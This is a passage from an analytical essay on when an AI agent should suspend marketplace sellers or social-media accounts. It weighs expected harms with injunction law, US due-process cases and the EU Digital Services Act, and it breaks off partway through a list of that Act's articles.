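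In the third case, a social network suspends a candidate's account for 30 days because an agent suspects an impostor is running it. The election is on day 20. The network can restore the account on day 30 and refund any wasted advertising, but it can't compensate the candidate for losing the election, because nobody can show that the candidate would otherwise have won. Offering money might make things worse. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, a reply to Goodin about islanders who lose their homeland, argues that ends-displacing compensation, which helps people pursue different ends from the ones they lost, can sometimes add to the harm.

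Diplock returned to cases like this in *NWL Ltd v Woods* (1979), in the House of Lords. Sometimes an interim decision effectively ends a dispute because the losing side has nothing left to gain from a trial. If money also couldn't properly compensate that side, he said, the judge should consider how likely the claimant was to win. Leaving the merits for later makes sense only if a later decision will matter.

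If an impostor is running the account and tells voters the wrong polling date, leaving it up would be just as permanent a mistake, because voters who miss the election can't vote in it later. Compensation can't repair either mistake, so the network needs to find out who is running the account before election day.

### Should the operator pay for wrongful holds?

When the loss is mainly income, the operator of an AI agent can promise to cover it if a hold proves unjustified, as an English court would require of a litigant seeking an interim injunction. The best argument for this is that the operator decides how readily the agent places holds and how quickly staff review them, while honest sellers bear the losses from mistakes.

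Suppose the marketplace earns 20 dollars a day in commission from each seller and places 1,000 wrongful holds a year. Cutting the review from ten days to five would save sellers 1 million dollars but the marketplace only 100,000 dollars in commission. If the extra reviewers cost 500,000 dollars, the marketplace has no financial reason to hire them. If it has to repay sellers, hiring the reviewers saves it 600,000 dollars after their salaries. Goodin suggests that many compensation schemes are partly a way of preventing harm, because whoever has to pay for the damage has a motive to avoid it.

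Repayment would also spread the loss. If 1,000 wrongful ten-day holds cost 2,000 dollars each, 100,000 honest sellers could cover them for 20 dollars each. Most small businesses would probably rather pay a 20-dollar fee than face a 1-in-100 chance of losing 2,000. If the marketplace set the fee in advance, it would keep whatever it saved by making fewer mistakes. The agent's designers could also use the marketplace's repayment records to measure the harm that holds do.

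Repaying sellers for wrongful holds might deter a marketplace from making justified ones. How much it does so depends partly on how much the marketplace refunds buyers. If it refunds them in full, ten days of missed fraud cost it 6,000 dollars and a wrongful ten-day hold costs it 2,000, which matches the real losses. If it refunds only a quarter, the missed fraud costs it 1,500 dollars, less than the wrongful hold, even though the fraud does three times as much harm. A marketplace that repays sellers in full should therefore also refund buyers in full.

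Repayment would also attract false claims. If staff cleared a fraudster by mistake, the marketplace would compensate the fraudster for the days when the hold prevented theft. A seller whose business was failing might provoke a hold to collect 200 dollars a day, perhaps after placing fake orders to make the business look healthy. The marketplace could reduce this by basing payments on a long record of verified sales and covering slightly less than the full loss. It could also refuse to pay for days that the seller added to the hold by ignoring its questions.

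The marketplace's incentives are a harder problem. If its staff decide which holds were wrongful, and each admission costs the company 2,000 dollars, the staff have a reason not to admit mistakes. In court, a judge decides whether the party who gave an undertaking has to pay. A marketplace could come closer to this by paying automatically whenever a hold ends without a finding of fraud, and by having someone independent check the findings.

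With those precautions, the case for repaying lost income seems stronger than the case against. The marketplace should pay as soon as staff clear the seller, and consider an advance if the business may not survive until then. Operators whose agents can delay an operation or silence a candidate should also pay for those agents' mistakes, but they shouldn't let an agent suspend people more readily because money is set aside to compensate them.

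## How strong a suspicion must be to justify a hold

Even a marketplace that repays sellers for wrongful holds has to decide how sure its agent must be before placing one. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a seller is a fraud. A hold would probably penalize an honest seller, but without one, buyers might face ten days of fraud. Judges face much the same choice when someone asks for an injunction before trial.

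### Comparing the cost of two mistakes

In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that judges deciding on interim relief should minimise "legally unjustified irreparable harm", meaning irreparable harm to whichever side turns out to be in the right. Eric Brooks (2023) thinks the idea is mistaken but acknowledges that it is close to a consensus among scholars.

The federal appeals judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned the idea into a formula. A judge should grant the injunction only if

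P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Here P is the chance that the claimant will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting. Harm to outsiders from a refusal is added to the left side, and harm to them from an injunction to the right. If the two sides' harms, Hp and Hd, are equal and no outsiders are affected, the claimant needs more than a 50% chance of winning.

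In that case, Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, had tried to drop its American distributor the day after their contract renewed. The distributor was holding between $10 million and almost $30 million worth of unsold staplers, and dealers might now refuse to buy them. The distributor was unlikely to collect damages later, because Hospital Products was close to insolvency. The trial judge ordered Hospital Products to honour the contract until trial, and Posner's court upheld the order by two votes to one.

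On the marketplace, the buyers are in the claimant's position, and *p* is the chance that the seller is a fraud. With daily losses of 600 dollars for buyers and 200 for an honest seller, the agent should place the hold if

p × 600 > (1 − p) × 200

which is true when *p* is above 200/800, or 25%. The length of the hold makes no difference as long as both losses grow steadily, since 6,000 and 2,000 dollars over ten days give the same answer.

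At 40% suspicion, leaving the seller alone for ten days costs buyers an expected 2,400 dollars (40% of 6,000). A hold costs the seller an expected 1,200 dollars (60% of 2,000). Under the formula, a hold is therefore the better choice even though the seller is probably honest.

### When a hold would ruin the seller

Now suppose the hold lasts 30 days and puts an honest seller out of business, which costs the seller a further 40,000 dollars. Thirty days of fraud would cost buyers 18,000 dollars, but a wrongful hold would cost the seller 46,000 (6,000 in lost income plus the 40,000). The threshold rises to 46,000/(46,000 + 18,000), or about 72%. The agent needs much stronger evidence to justify this hold, even though the seller's behaviour looks the same.

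It isn't obvious which losses to count in the seller's 40,000 dollars. Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction and blamed the injunction. Posner accepted that pushing a firm into insolvency counts against an injunction, but he didn't accept the shareholders' whole loss as the measure of harm. Bankruptcy mainly divides up losses that a failing business has already made. It adds administrative costs, and perhaps the loss of the extra value the assets had as part of a working firm. By this reasoning, the seller's figure should include the value of customers and a reputation that disappear with the business, but not stock that creditors can resell. If only 10,000 of the 40,000 dollars disappears, the threshold drops to about 47%.

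Repayment also complicates the formula, which counts only irreparable harm. If the marketplace reliably repaid sellers 150 of the 200 dollars they lose each day, only 50 would remain, and the threshold for an ordinary hold would drop from 25% to about 8%. If it repaid everything, almost any suspicion would justify a hold. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, would likewise have courts ignore any loss that the claimant's security will cover. Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz went further and proposed an injunction for every claimant who has some case and posts a bond for the defendant's damages. Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, replied that courts should still consider how strong the claimant's case is.

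A simpler reason for the marketplace not to lower the threshold is that repaying the seller only moves the loss to the marketplace itself. If the agent counts the full 200 dollars no matter who pays, the threshold stays at 25%.

Security can also help the seller. Bray describes "no-injunction bonds", with which a defendant guarantees to cover the claimant's losses so that no injunction is needed. A seller could likewise deposit 6,000 dollars to keep trading during a ten-day review. This would deter most fraudsters, but an honest seller with no savings couldn't afford it.

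### Comparing consequences alone

When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decides whether to grant an interim order, it mostly disregards how likely the applicant is to win. According to the court's *Preliminary injunctions*, the judges weigh the consequences of refusing the order if the applicant later wins against the consequences of granting it if the applicant later loses, without considering which mistake is more likely. German lawyers call this method the double hypothesis. The judges skip the comparison only if the case is inadmissible or clearly unfounded, in which case they refuse the order.

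The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) applied this method to a suspended account. Facebook had judged an article by a right-wing party to be hate speech and stopped the party from posting for 30 days. After the party objected, Facebook disabled its profile. The court did not decide whether Facebook was entitled to do this, because that raised difficult legal questions. But European elections were approaching, and without the account the party would lose an essential way to reach voters. If Facebook turned out to be right, hosting the party for a short time would do much less harm. The court ordered Facebook to restore access until the elections were over.

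The double hypothesis sets *P* in the formula at one half and compares the two harms directly. This gives strange results in the seller's case. Ten days of fraud does more harm than a ten-day hold, so the agent would have to place the hold even at 5% suspicion, provided the suspicion isn't clearly unfounded. If a 30-day hold would ruin the seller, the agent could never place it, even at 95% suspicion.

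Some American judges have moved in the opposite direction. Bray, in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, finds that federal courts increasingly decide on interim relief solely by which side is right in law. In 2022 the Supreme Court suspended a federal rule on vaccination and testing at work. The government expected the rule to save more than 6,500 lives, while employers and states expected it to cost billions of dollars. The Court found the rule unlawful and declined to weigh these effects against each other. Eric Brooks approves, arguing that a court that can't consider such effects in its final decision shouldn't consider them a few months earlier. A marketplace that copied this approach would place a hold whenever the seller was more likely than not to be a fraud, however much harm the hold did.

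| What the agent considers | 10-day hold, seller survives | 30-day hold, honest seller ruined |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and harm | Hold above 25% | Hold above about 72% |
| Harm only | Hold unless clearly unfounded | Never hold |
| Probability only | Hold above 50% | Hold above 50% |

The German approach makes more sense in its own setting than on the marketplace. The court sees few cases and rarely intervenes. According to Hoof's *Eilrechtsschutz durch das Bundesverfassungsgericht*, its two main panels granted 1 of 109 applications for interim orders in 2011 and none of 85 in 2012, though its smaller chambers granted some. The court also has to answer the legal question later, so it has good reason not to commit itself early. An agent that screens a huge number of sellers and ignores probability would put a hold on anyone who looked slightly odd.

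The court does make exceptions. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) held that it may be appropriate to look at the merits at the interim stage when someone challenges Germany's approval of a treaty, because the country might otherwise bind itself to something unconstitutional. But the court has resisted extending this to every decision that can't be undone. In March 2025, after voters had elected a new parliament, members of parliament tried to stop the outgoing one from meeting to amend the constitution. The court refused their request, holding that the threat of irreversible consequences is something to weigh but is not in itself a reason to examine the merits (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025).

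Hoof and most other German scholars who have written on the question think the court should examine the merits more often. Hoof also doubts that the court really ignores them. A study of its published decisions up to 1992 found that applicants who won an interim order rarely went on to lose the case, which Hoof considers unlikely to be chance. If the judges weigh the merits without saying so, nobody can check how much weight they give them. A marketplace can avoid this problem by writing down its agent's threshold.

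### Numbers that nobody knows

Judge Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, complained that his colleagues had introduced a formula without putting any numbers into it. Nobody could say exactly how likely the injunction was to be a mistake. He thought the formula offered "a seductive but deceptive security" and would encourage lawyers to dress up their arguments with figures. Posner had tried to prevent this objection by writing that the formula was only a short way of showing how the familiar factors fit together and did not set a new legal standard.

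Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes, agrees that the formula helps in that way but thinks that even with complete data, no single number could represent any of its variables, because each covers a range of possible outcomes with different probabilities. He suggests that judges think in rougher terms, such as whether a case is strong or weak and whether the harm is severe or slight.

This is a good reason not to trust the second digit of a threshold, but a rough threshold can still be useful. Suppose the marketplace knows only that a fraudulent seller costs buyers between 300 and 1,200 dollars a day. The threshold is then between 14% and 40%. Whatever its exact value, an agent that is 90% sure of fraud should place the hold, and one that is 5% sure should not. The exact value matters only for sellers whose probability of fraud falls between 14% and 40%, and staff could look at those first.

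A marketplace can also test its probabilities, which a judge deciding a single case can't do. If the agent gives 1,000 sellers a 40% chance of being frauds, and staff later find fraud in about 400 of them, the estimate is accurate. Without a check like this, the marketplace has no good reason to treat the agent's confidence score as a probability. Staff would also need to review a random sample of the sellers the agent left alone to estimate how many frauds it had missed.

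Eric Brooks has a different objection, which better data wouldn't answer. He argues that the formula shouldn't multiply the chance that the law favours the claimant by the judge's own estimate of the harms, because the law already reflects society's judgement about which harms matter. He compares this to diagnosing obesity by multiplying a patient's body mass index by their waist size, which gives a meaningless number even though either measure might be useful by itself.

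This objection has some force in legal disputes. Brooks describes a case in which a court put one tribe's casino on hold at another tribe's request. The judge said almost nothing about who had the legal right to control gambling on the land, and relied on the risk of crime and the second tribe's loss of authority. But whether a seller is stealing from buyers is a question of fact. If a fraudulent seller takes 600 dollars a day from buyers, a 40% chance of fraud means an ordinary expected loss of 240 dollars a day. Brooks accepts such calculations in accident law. His objection would matter more if the agent suspected a seller of breaking a vague rule, such as one against "misleading" descriptions. Then *p* would partly be a guess about how staff will interpret the rule, and the agent might be penalising harmful conduct that no rule forbids.

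The harms may also be hard to compare. The 600 dollars might come from 30 buyers who lose 20 dollars each, while the 200 dollars might be one household's whole income for the day. If the marketplace decided that a dollar lost by the seller matters three times as much, the threshold would be 600/1,200, or 50%. That weighting is a moral judgement, which data about fraud cannot settle. For the suspended candidate or the patient waiting for an operation, it may be impossible to put a sensible price on the harm. Laycock's rough categories are probably the best anyone can do in those cases.

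### A million sellers

So far the agent has been given the probability that a seller is fraudulent. In practice that probability depends heavily on how common fraud is. Suppose the marketplace has a million sellers, 1% of them fraudulent, and the agent flags 95% of the fraudulent sellers and 1% of the honest ones.

| | Sellers | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 9,900 |
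| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,400 |

Most sellers under a hold are innocent, because there are 99 honest sellers for every fraudulent one. The chance that a flagged seller is fraudulent is 9,500/19,400, or about 49%. This is well above 25%, so the policy passes the cost test. With ten-day holds, it saves buyers $57 million and costs honest sellers $19.8 million.

The result depends on fraud being fairly common. If only 0.1% of sellers were fraudulent, the same agent would place 950 justified holds and 9,990 wrongful ones. It would save buyers 5.7 million dollars and cost honest sellers about 20 million. The savings and losses are equal when about 0.35% of sellers are fraudulent. An agent that worked well in a category where fraud is common could do more harm than good in one where it is rare, even if it were equally accurate in both.

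A policy can also pass the test on average when many of its holds don't. Suppose the agent has strong evidence against 9,400 of the flagged sellers, of whom 8,500 (about 90%) are frauds, and weak evidence against the other 10,000, of whom 1,000 (10%) are frauds. Holding the second group saves buyers 6 million dollars but costs honest sellers 18 million. Leaving that group alone would cut wrongful holds from 9,900 to 900 and make the marketplace's sellers and buyers together 12 million dollars better off. So a marketplace should check whether each hold passes the test on the evidence about that seller before asking whether it is acceptable that most people under a hold are innocent.

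Some unfairness remains even then. At a threshold of 25%, the agent may hold three honest sellers to stop one fraud. No criminal court would convict on those odds, but a hold isn't a conviction, and people accept some precautions that mostly affect the innocent. For example, health officials may quarantine everyone exposed to a disease, although most of them may not have it.

One argument for accepting the policy is that honest sellers also benefit when buyers trust the marketplace. Many sellers would probably accept a 1% chance of losing 2,000 dollars, or 20 dollars on average, in exchange for 95% less fraud. But the argument works only if the risk is spread evenly. Newcomers' accounts look unusual because they have no history. If all 9,900 mistakes fell on 99,000 newcomers, each would face a 10% chance of a hold and an expected loss of 200 dollars, while established sellers would benefit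 without bearing any of the risk.

The argument is much weaker when a hold can ruin someone, because few people would accept even a small chance of losing their business for a slightly safer marketplace. The policy would also cost honest sellers more than it saved buyers, about 455 million dollars against 171 million, if every wrongful hold lasted 30 days and ruined the seller.

A marketplace that finds this unfair could set a floor of 50%, so that it never holds anyone who is probably honest, whatever the costs. It would then not hold a seller at 40% suspicion, which raises the expected loss over ten days from 1,200 dollars to 2,400. The lower threshold seems defensible for short holds if the marketplace compensates innocent sellers, since they lose little in the end. Without compensation, the case for the floor is much stronger, because without a floor the same few people pay for everyone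 else's protection.

### Paying for time to learn

Comparing expected harms sets no limit on how long a hold can last. At 40% suspicion, a hold does less expected harm than leaving the seller alone on the first day, and the same is true on the hundredth day if nobody has learned anything new. Under this test, the marketplace could therefore keep the hold in place forever, which amounts to closing the account on evidence that nobody would accept for closure.

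Option value justifies a hold only while someone is investigating. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed it for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. If more will be known later, someone who compares only today's expected costs and benefits will be too ready to develop.

Eric Brooks thinks option value is the real reason for interim relief. He imagines a judge deciding whether to let an execution go ahead after the prisoner raises a new argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. The judge is inclined to reject the argument, but sees a 40% chance of changing her mind if she hears more evidence. She should obviously postpone the execution, even though she currently thinks it is lawful.

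To show the value of learning in the seller's case, the table gives the expected loss over a 100-day season at 40% suspicion. It assumes that a review is always correct and that the seller stays in business through the hold.

| | Nobody investigates | Review ends on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller keeps trading | $24,000 | $2,400 |
| Payouts on hold | $12,000 | $1,200 |

The hold cuts the loss by half, while the review cuts it by nine-tenths. A review alone is far better than a hold alone. If a marketplace must choose between more holds and more reviewers, it should usually hire the reviewers.

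A hold can also make it harder to learn whether the suspicion is correct. Bray points out that judges learn from events in the world as well as from the evidence the parties gather, and that an injunction may prevent those events. A seller who can't ship orders can't show that new customers receive their goods, so reviewers have to rely on older orders and on documents such as suppliers' invoices. Bray also warns that a judge who has publicly predicted the outcome may become attached to the prediction. Staff who see the agent's score before the evidence may become attached to the score in the same way.

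Because the marketplace can think again, it doesn't have to choose between a 30-day hold and no hold. Take the seller whose savings run out on day 20 of a 30-day review. At 40% suspicion, the expected losses are as follows:

- A 30-day hold costs 27,600 dollars, mostly because of the risk of ruining an honest seller.
- No hold costs 7,200 dollars in fraud.
- A hold that ends after 20 days costs 4,800 dollars, half of it in the seller's lost income and half in fraud during the last ten days.

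The 20-day hold is better than either a 30-day hold or none. The first 20 days require only 25% suspicion, because an honest seller loses income but keeps the business. Continuing past day 20 requires 87.5%, because it would cost an honest seller 42,000 dollars, while releasing a fraudulent seller would cost buyers 6,000. If the marketplace had to choose at the start between 30 days and nothing, a hold would be justified only if suspicion were at least about 72%.

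Courts can work the same way. In the stapler case, Posner noted that the balance of harms might change if the injunction lasted for years, and left it to the trial judge to reconsider. Bray thinks judges should plan for this from the start by granting more orders with an end date and asking both sides to name milestones that would show whether to extend them. On the marketplace, a milestone might be a supplier's reply about whether the seller's invoices are real. If the supplier confirms them on the second day, the suspicion may fall below 25%, and the agent would then no longer have grounds for the hold, even with eight days left in the review.

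## Whether the person affected is heard before or after

New evidence can end a hold early, and the seller often has most of it. The marketplace can ask for the seller's side before or after it places the hold. Asking first spares some honest sellers the hold, but it also warns the fraudulent ones.

American judges have often had to decide whether a hearing must come before the government acts or can come after. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process, and the Supreme Court counts welfare payments, professional licences and tenured government jobs as property. The Court has consistently required some kind of hearing before such a loss becomes final. The harder cases concern temporary losses, when an official wants to act before holding a hearing. These cases can guide a private marketplace only by analogy.

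### From welfare to police pay

The strictest rule comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare payments could be stopped. Until then, when New York City's welfare department thought someone no longer qualified, it sent a letter giving its reasons and allowing seven days to ask a senior official for a review. The recipient could send a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official agreed with the department, payments stopped immediately. A full hearing came later, and anyone who won it received all the missed payments.

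The Court held that this was not enough, because it could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who is struggling to find food also has less energy to fight a decision. Before stopping payments, the city therefore had to let recipients speak, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. The official who decided had to give reasons and could not have taken part in the original decision. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people who were defrauding it, many of whom could never pay the money back. The majority accepted that this money would probably be lost, but thought the city could limit the cost by holding hearings quickly.

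Six years later, the Court took a different view of disability benefits in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had collected reports from Eldridge's doctor and a psychiatric consultant and told him it thought his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing, and his benefits stopped anyway. He could then have asked for a full hearing, but claimants were waiting more than a year from the cutoff for a decision. The Court held that the procedure was lawful after considering three factors:

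1. the private interest that the official action affects
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, so the Court expected most claimants to have something else to live on. The decision to stop benefits rested mainly on medical reports, and doctors can explain their findings well in writing. And if benefits continued until the hearing, almost everyone would demand one, at the expense of other claimants.

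Justice William Brennan wrote in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent that Eldridge's family had in the meantime lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The majority's assumption about other resources was badly wrong in Eldridge's case, but the majority held that procedures should suit most cases.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Claimants who appealed to a full hearing won 58.6% of the time, but those reversals were only 3.3% of all decisions to deny benefits. The second figure counts everyone who gave up before a full hearing as correctly refused, so it probably understates the errors.

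In *Mathews*, the Court allowed the full hearing to come after the agency acted, but it did not permit the agency to act without listening. Eldridge had received the agency's reasons, had the right to inspect his file and had replied in writing before he lost his benefits.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a suspension that might end before any hearing took place. John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. One of his horses finished second, and a urine test then showed a drug. State rules presumed that the trainer had either drugged the horse or guarded it carelessly. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. Sixteen days after telling him about the test, the racing board suspended him for 15 days. He could ask for a hearing, but the law set no deadline for holding one and gave the board up to 30 days after the hearing to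 decide.

The Court held that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing, because the test gave it probable cause (reasonable grounds for suspicion) and it had to protect the public from crooked races. But the suspension was unconstitutional because the state had not guaranteed him a prompt hearing afterwards, and it had no good reason to delay one once he was suspended. Brennan and three other justices added that horse owners quickly find another trainer and often stay with the new one, so a hearing has to come while the trainer can still avoid that harm.

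The U.S. Supreme Court's *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) allowed a much longer wait. A grand jury had indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him 41 days later without hearing from him. By law, it had 30 days from his request to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. The justices unanimously accepted this after considering the harm of delay to the suspended person, the government's reasons for it, and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. The grand jury had already found probable cause, and the indictment had damaged his reputation. The justices also thought a rushed decision might hurt him, since an agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place.

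*Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a university police officer whom state police arrested in a drug raid and charged with a felony. The university suspended him without pay the same day. The Court held unanimously that the university didn't have to hear him first, because the arrest and charges came from an independent body and gave it enough reason to suspend him, and that it didn't have to keep paying him. But the charges were dropped within a week, and he first got to tell his side 17 days after they were dropped. Even then, officials didn't mention a confession that the police said he had made, so he couldn't respond to it. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the university had heard him soon enough.

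| Case | Chance to respond beforehand | Wait afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* | Written statement | Legal limit of 22 working days, not kept in practice | Oral hearing must come first |
| *Mathews* | Written reply and access to the file | More than a year | Lawful |
| *Barchi* | Informal, during 16 days' warning | No deadline for a hearing | Suspending first lawful, but not without a prompt hearing |
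| *Mallen* | None from the FDIC | Up to 90 days from the request | Lawful |
| *Homar* | None | 23 days to the first meeting | Suspending first lawful, promptness undecided |

### The price of acting first

In the last three cases, the authority could act first because it had an urgent reason and evidence beyond its own hunch, but it had to give the person a prompt hearing afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar minimum to schools in *Goss v. Lopez*. It found temporary suspensions of Ohio students unlawful because nobody had heard the students beforehand or within a reasonable time afterwards.

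What counts as a prompt decision varies from case to case. Ninety days was an acceptable wait for a banker under indictment, but a trainer facing a 15-day suspension needed a decision almost at once. A seller close to bankruptcy may need one just as quickly.

The claims of urgency deserve some scepticism, because an authority that can wait before acting usually has time to hear the person affected. Brennan pointed out that New York had waited 16 days before suspending Barchi, which hardly suggests an emergency. The FDIC had 41 days to ask the bank president for his side.

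The marketplace's evidence may also be weaker than in these cases, because the fraud score comes from the same agent that places the hold, whereas a grand jury or a police force is separate from the body that imposes the suspension. A supplier's statement that an invoice is forged would be much closer to independent evidence. The marketplace should also check that the evidence is still valid, since Homar remained suspended after the charges against him were dismissed.

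The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, sets a general rule for federal licences in section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or withdraw a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct at issue and a chance to show or achieve compliance. It can skip this step if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

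The rule works well for sellers who have let a document expire, because they can send a new one. It gives suspected fraudsters little protection, since fraud is wilful by definition. An honest seller suspected of fraud has done nothing wilful but can still go without notice, because the agency decides whether to skip it before anyone has established what happened. "Public interest" is also broad enough to cover almost any hold that protects buyers.

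New York later adopted a narrower exception, which the Court described in a footnote to *Barchi*. A state agency could suspend a licence without a prior hearing only if it found that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action" and said so in its order. A state court cancelled a racetrack vet's suspension because the racing board had made no such finding. A marketplace could require its agent to make a similar finding.

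### Is a suspension a "neutral act"?

Employers in England sometimes call suspension a "neutral act", meaning that it implies no judgement of the employee and only allows an investigation to take place. If that were true, the employee would have little to contest at a hearing.

In *Mezey*, a 2007 case involving a mental health trust, a Court of Appeal judge rejected the description. According to Legal Island's *London Borough of Lambeth v Agoreyo [2019]* (2019), the judge said that suspension "changes the status quo from work to no work" and inevitably casts a shadow. The employee loses something on the first day, even if the employer hasn't made up its mind.

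Simone Agoreyo, who taught five- and six-year-olds in London, faced three allegations of using unreasonable force on pupils. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal finds for local authority over teacher suspension* reports that she had already asked for more help with the children. The head teacher had dismissed two of the allegations, according to Employment Buddy's *Lesson learnt…suspension of teacher was not a neutral act* (2017), but the executive head suspended her. The suspension letter described this as a neutral act that would allow a fair investigation. She resigned the same day and sued.

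Three courts considered her claim. The County Court dismissed it, finding that the school had not broken her contract. The High Court reversed that decision in 2017. Cloisters' *London Borough of Lambeth v Agoreyo* reports that the High Court called the suspension a "knee-jerk reaction" and said it was not neutral. According to 11KBW, the court also said that suspension should not be a routine response to the need for an investigation, and that employers must consider alternatives.

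In 2019 the Court of Appeal restored the trial judge's decision because the High Court judge had wrongly replaced the trial judge's view of the facts with his own. Hosking (2019), in *Reasonable and proper cause for suspension*, explains that the legal question is whether the employer had reasonable and proper cause for conduct that seriously damaged trust between the two sides. Asking whether the suspension was neutral is unlikely to help answer that question.

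The school won, but not because of the label. An employer can admit that a suspension does harm and still justify it with a good enough reason. The same approach suits the marketplace, where a hold harms an honest seller just as much whatever it is called. The label still matters in practice, because staff who think of a hold as neutral have less reason to ask whether it is necessary.

### An agent that can ask within minutes

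In *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, officials argued that prior hearings cost too much, partly because they would have to keep paying benefits while people waited. That argument is much weaker on the marketplace, because an AI agent can send a seller the relevant facts, ask questions and assess the reply within minutes.

In the marketplace with a million sellers, the agent flags 9,500 fraudulent sellers and 9,900 honest ones. If a hearing with staff costs 50 dollars and an automated exchange with the agent costs 50 cents, hearing all of them costs 970,000 dollars with staff and 9,700 with the agent. Each hour spent asking questions exposes buyers to about 25 dollars of fraud per fraudulent seller, so a fraudster would gain little by demanding a hearing just to buy time.

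The seller's interest is large by comparison. A seller who lives on the payouts may be closer to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* than to the typical claimant the Court had in mind in *Mathews*. The marketplace usually doesn't know how much a seller has saved, so it can't safely assume the seller can wait.

The value of asking sellers depends on whether their answers separate the honest from the fraudulent. Suppose half of the honest sellers clear themselves, while 5% of the fraudulent ones are wrongly cleared and trade for another ten days. Honest sellers save 9.9 million dollars, and buyers lose 2.85 million. With these numbers of sellers, the savings exceed the losses as long as asking clears honest sellers at a rate at least about three times that of fraudulent ones.

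Some suspicions are easier than others to resolve by hearing from the person affected. In *Mathews*, the Court distinguished medical evidence, which people can present well on paper, from disputes about whether someone is telling the truth. If the agent suspects that orders never shipped, the seller can send tracking numbers, and the agent can check them with the courier. If it suspects that the seller knew some handbags were counterfeit, the answer depends largely on whether to believe the seller, and a short exchange of messages may do little to settle that.

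### Warning the suspect

The best argument against asking first is that a warning lets a fraudster move the money. Suppose each of the 9,500 fraudulent sellers has 3,000 dollars in the account that the marketplace could use to refund buyers. If half of them withdraw it when the agent's first message arrives, buyers lose another 14.25 million dollars, more than the exchange saves.

The agent can prevent this by pausing payouts for an hour while it questions the sellers. An honest seller would lose at most an hour's income, about 8 dollars, or roughly 82,500 dollars across all 9,900 honest sellers. If a seller's answers are convincing, the agent lifts the pause. Otherwise it can place the ten-day hold, and the seller will have been heard before most of the loss begins. In legal terms, the marketplace still acts first and holds a hearing afterwards, but the seller waits an hour instead of 90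 days.

Warning the person still carries some risk during the pause. A fraudster may delete messages, coach an accomplice or open another account. The explanation can also reveal how the agent detects fraud. If the agent tells a seller that it noticed five accounts using the same bank details, fraudsters can learn to use different details for each account.

A vague notice would protect the scoring method but leave an honest seller guessing, much as Homar couldn't answer a confession that nobody had mentioned to him. Section 558(c) offers a compromise, since it requires notice of facts or conduct but not of how the agency found them. The marketplace could tell the seller which orders, complaints and documents caused concern without revealing the method. Where the suspicion rests almost entirely on signals that the marketplace won't reveal, the seller can't answer it properly, so staff should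 review the case before a long hold begins.

### Would it be a real hearing?

The Supreme Court requires a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", and a rapid exchange with software could fail both requirements. A message sent at three in the morning with an hour to reply is useless to a seller who is asleep. Other sellers may need a day to get an invoice from a supplier or to find help from someone who writes better English.

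An agent could improve on New York's old procedure in one respect. The Court objected to written statements partly because many recipients couldn't write well and couldn't adapt their arguments to what the official thought important. An agent can ask follow-up questions in the seller's own language and explain which point remains unresolved. But a fraudster can also use AI to write fluent answers and forge invoices. An agent that rewards good explanations may clear the most practised liars, so it should give more weight to evidence it can check with a courier, a bank or a supplier than to the explanation itself.

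Impartiality is harder to achieve. Under *Goldberg*, the decision-maker can't have taken part in the decision under review, so the agent that flagged the seller shouldn't also judge the reply. A second copy of the same model is little better, because it may misread the pattern in the same way. For a long hold, the marketplace needs a reviewer who can reach a different conclusion, and some laws require that reviewer to be a person.

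The agent should also not treat the seller's silence as an admission of guilt. If it has strong evidence and hears nothing within the hour, it may have to place the hold to protect buyers. When the seller wakes up and sends the tracking numbers, the agent should check them immediately instead of leaving them for staff to review in ten days.

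## How often wrongful account suspensions are undone, and how fast

Once a marketplace confirms a seller's tracking numbers, it can restore the seller's payouts within seconds. Platforms often take much longer to reverse mistaken suspensions, and they never reverse some of them. The share they reverse is hard to determine because most published figures measure something slightly different.

The fullest records come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their decisions, handle complaints and publish the number of complaints they receive.

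### Complaining under the Digital Services Act

Four articles of the Act matter most to someone who loses an account.

- **Article 17** requires the platform to give reasons when it suspends an account or restricts payments because of something illegal or against its terms. It has to set out the facts it relied on, disclose any use of automated tools, name the rule and explain how to challenge the decision.
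- **Article 20** gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform has to deal with complaints promptly, but the article sets no number of days. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and software alone may not make them.
- **Article 21** lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with it in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.
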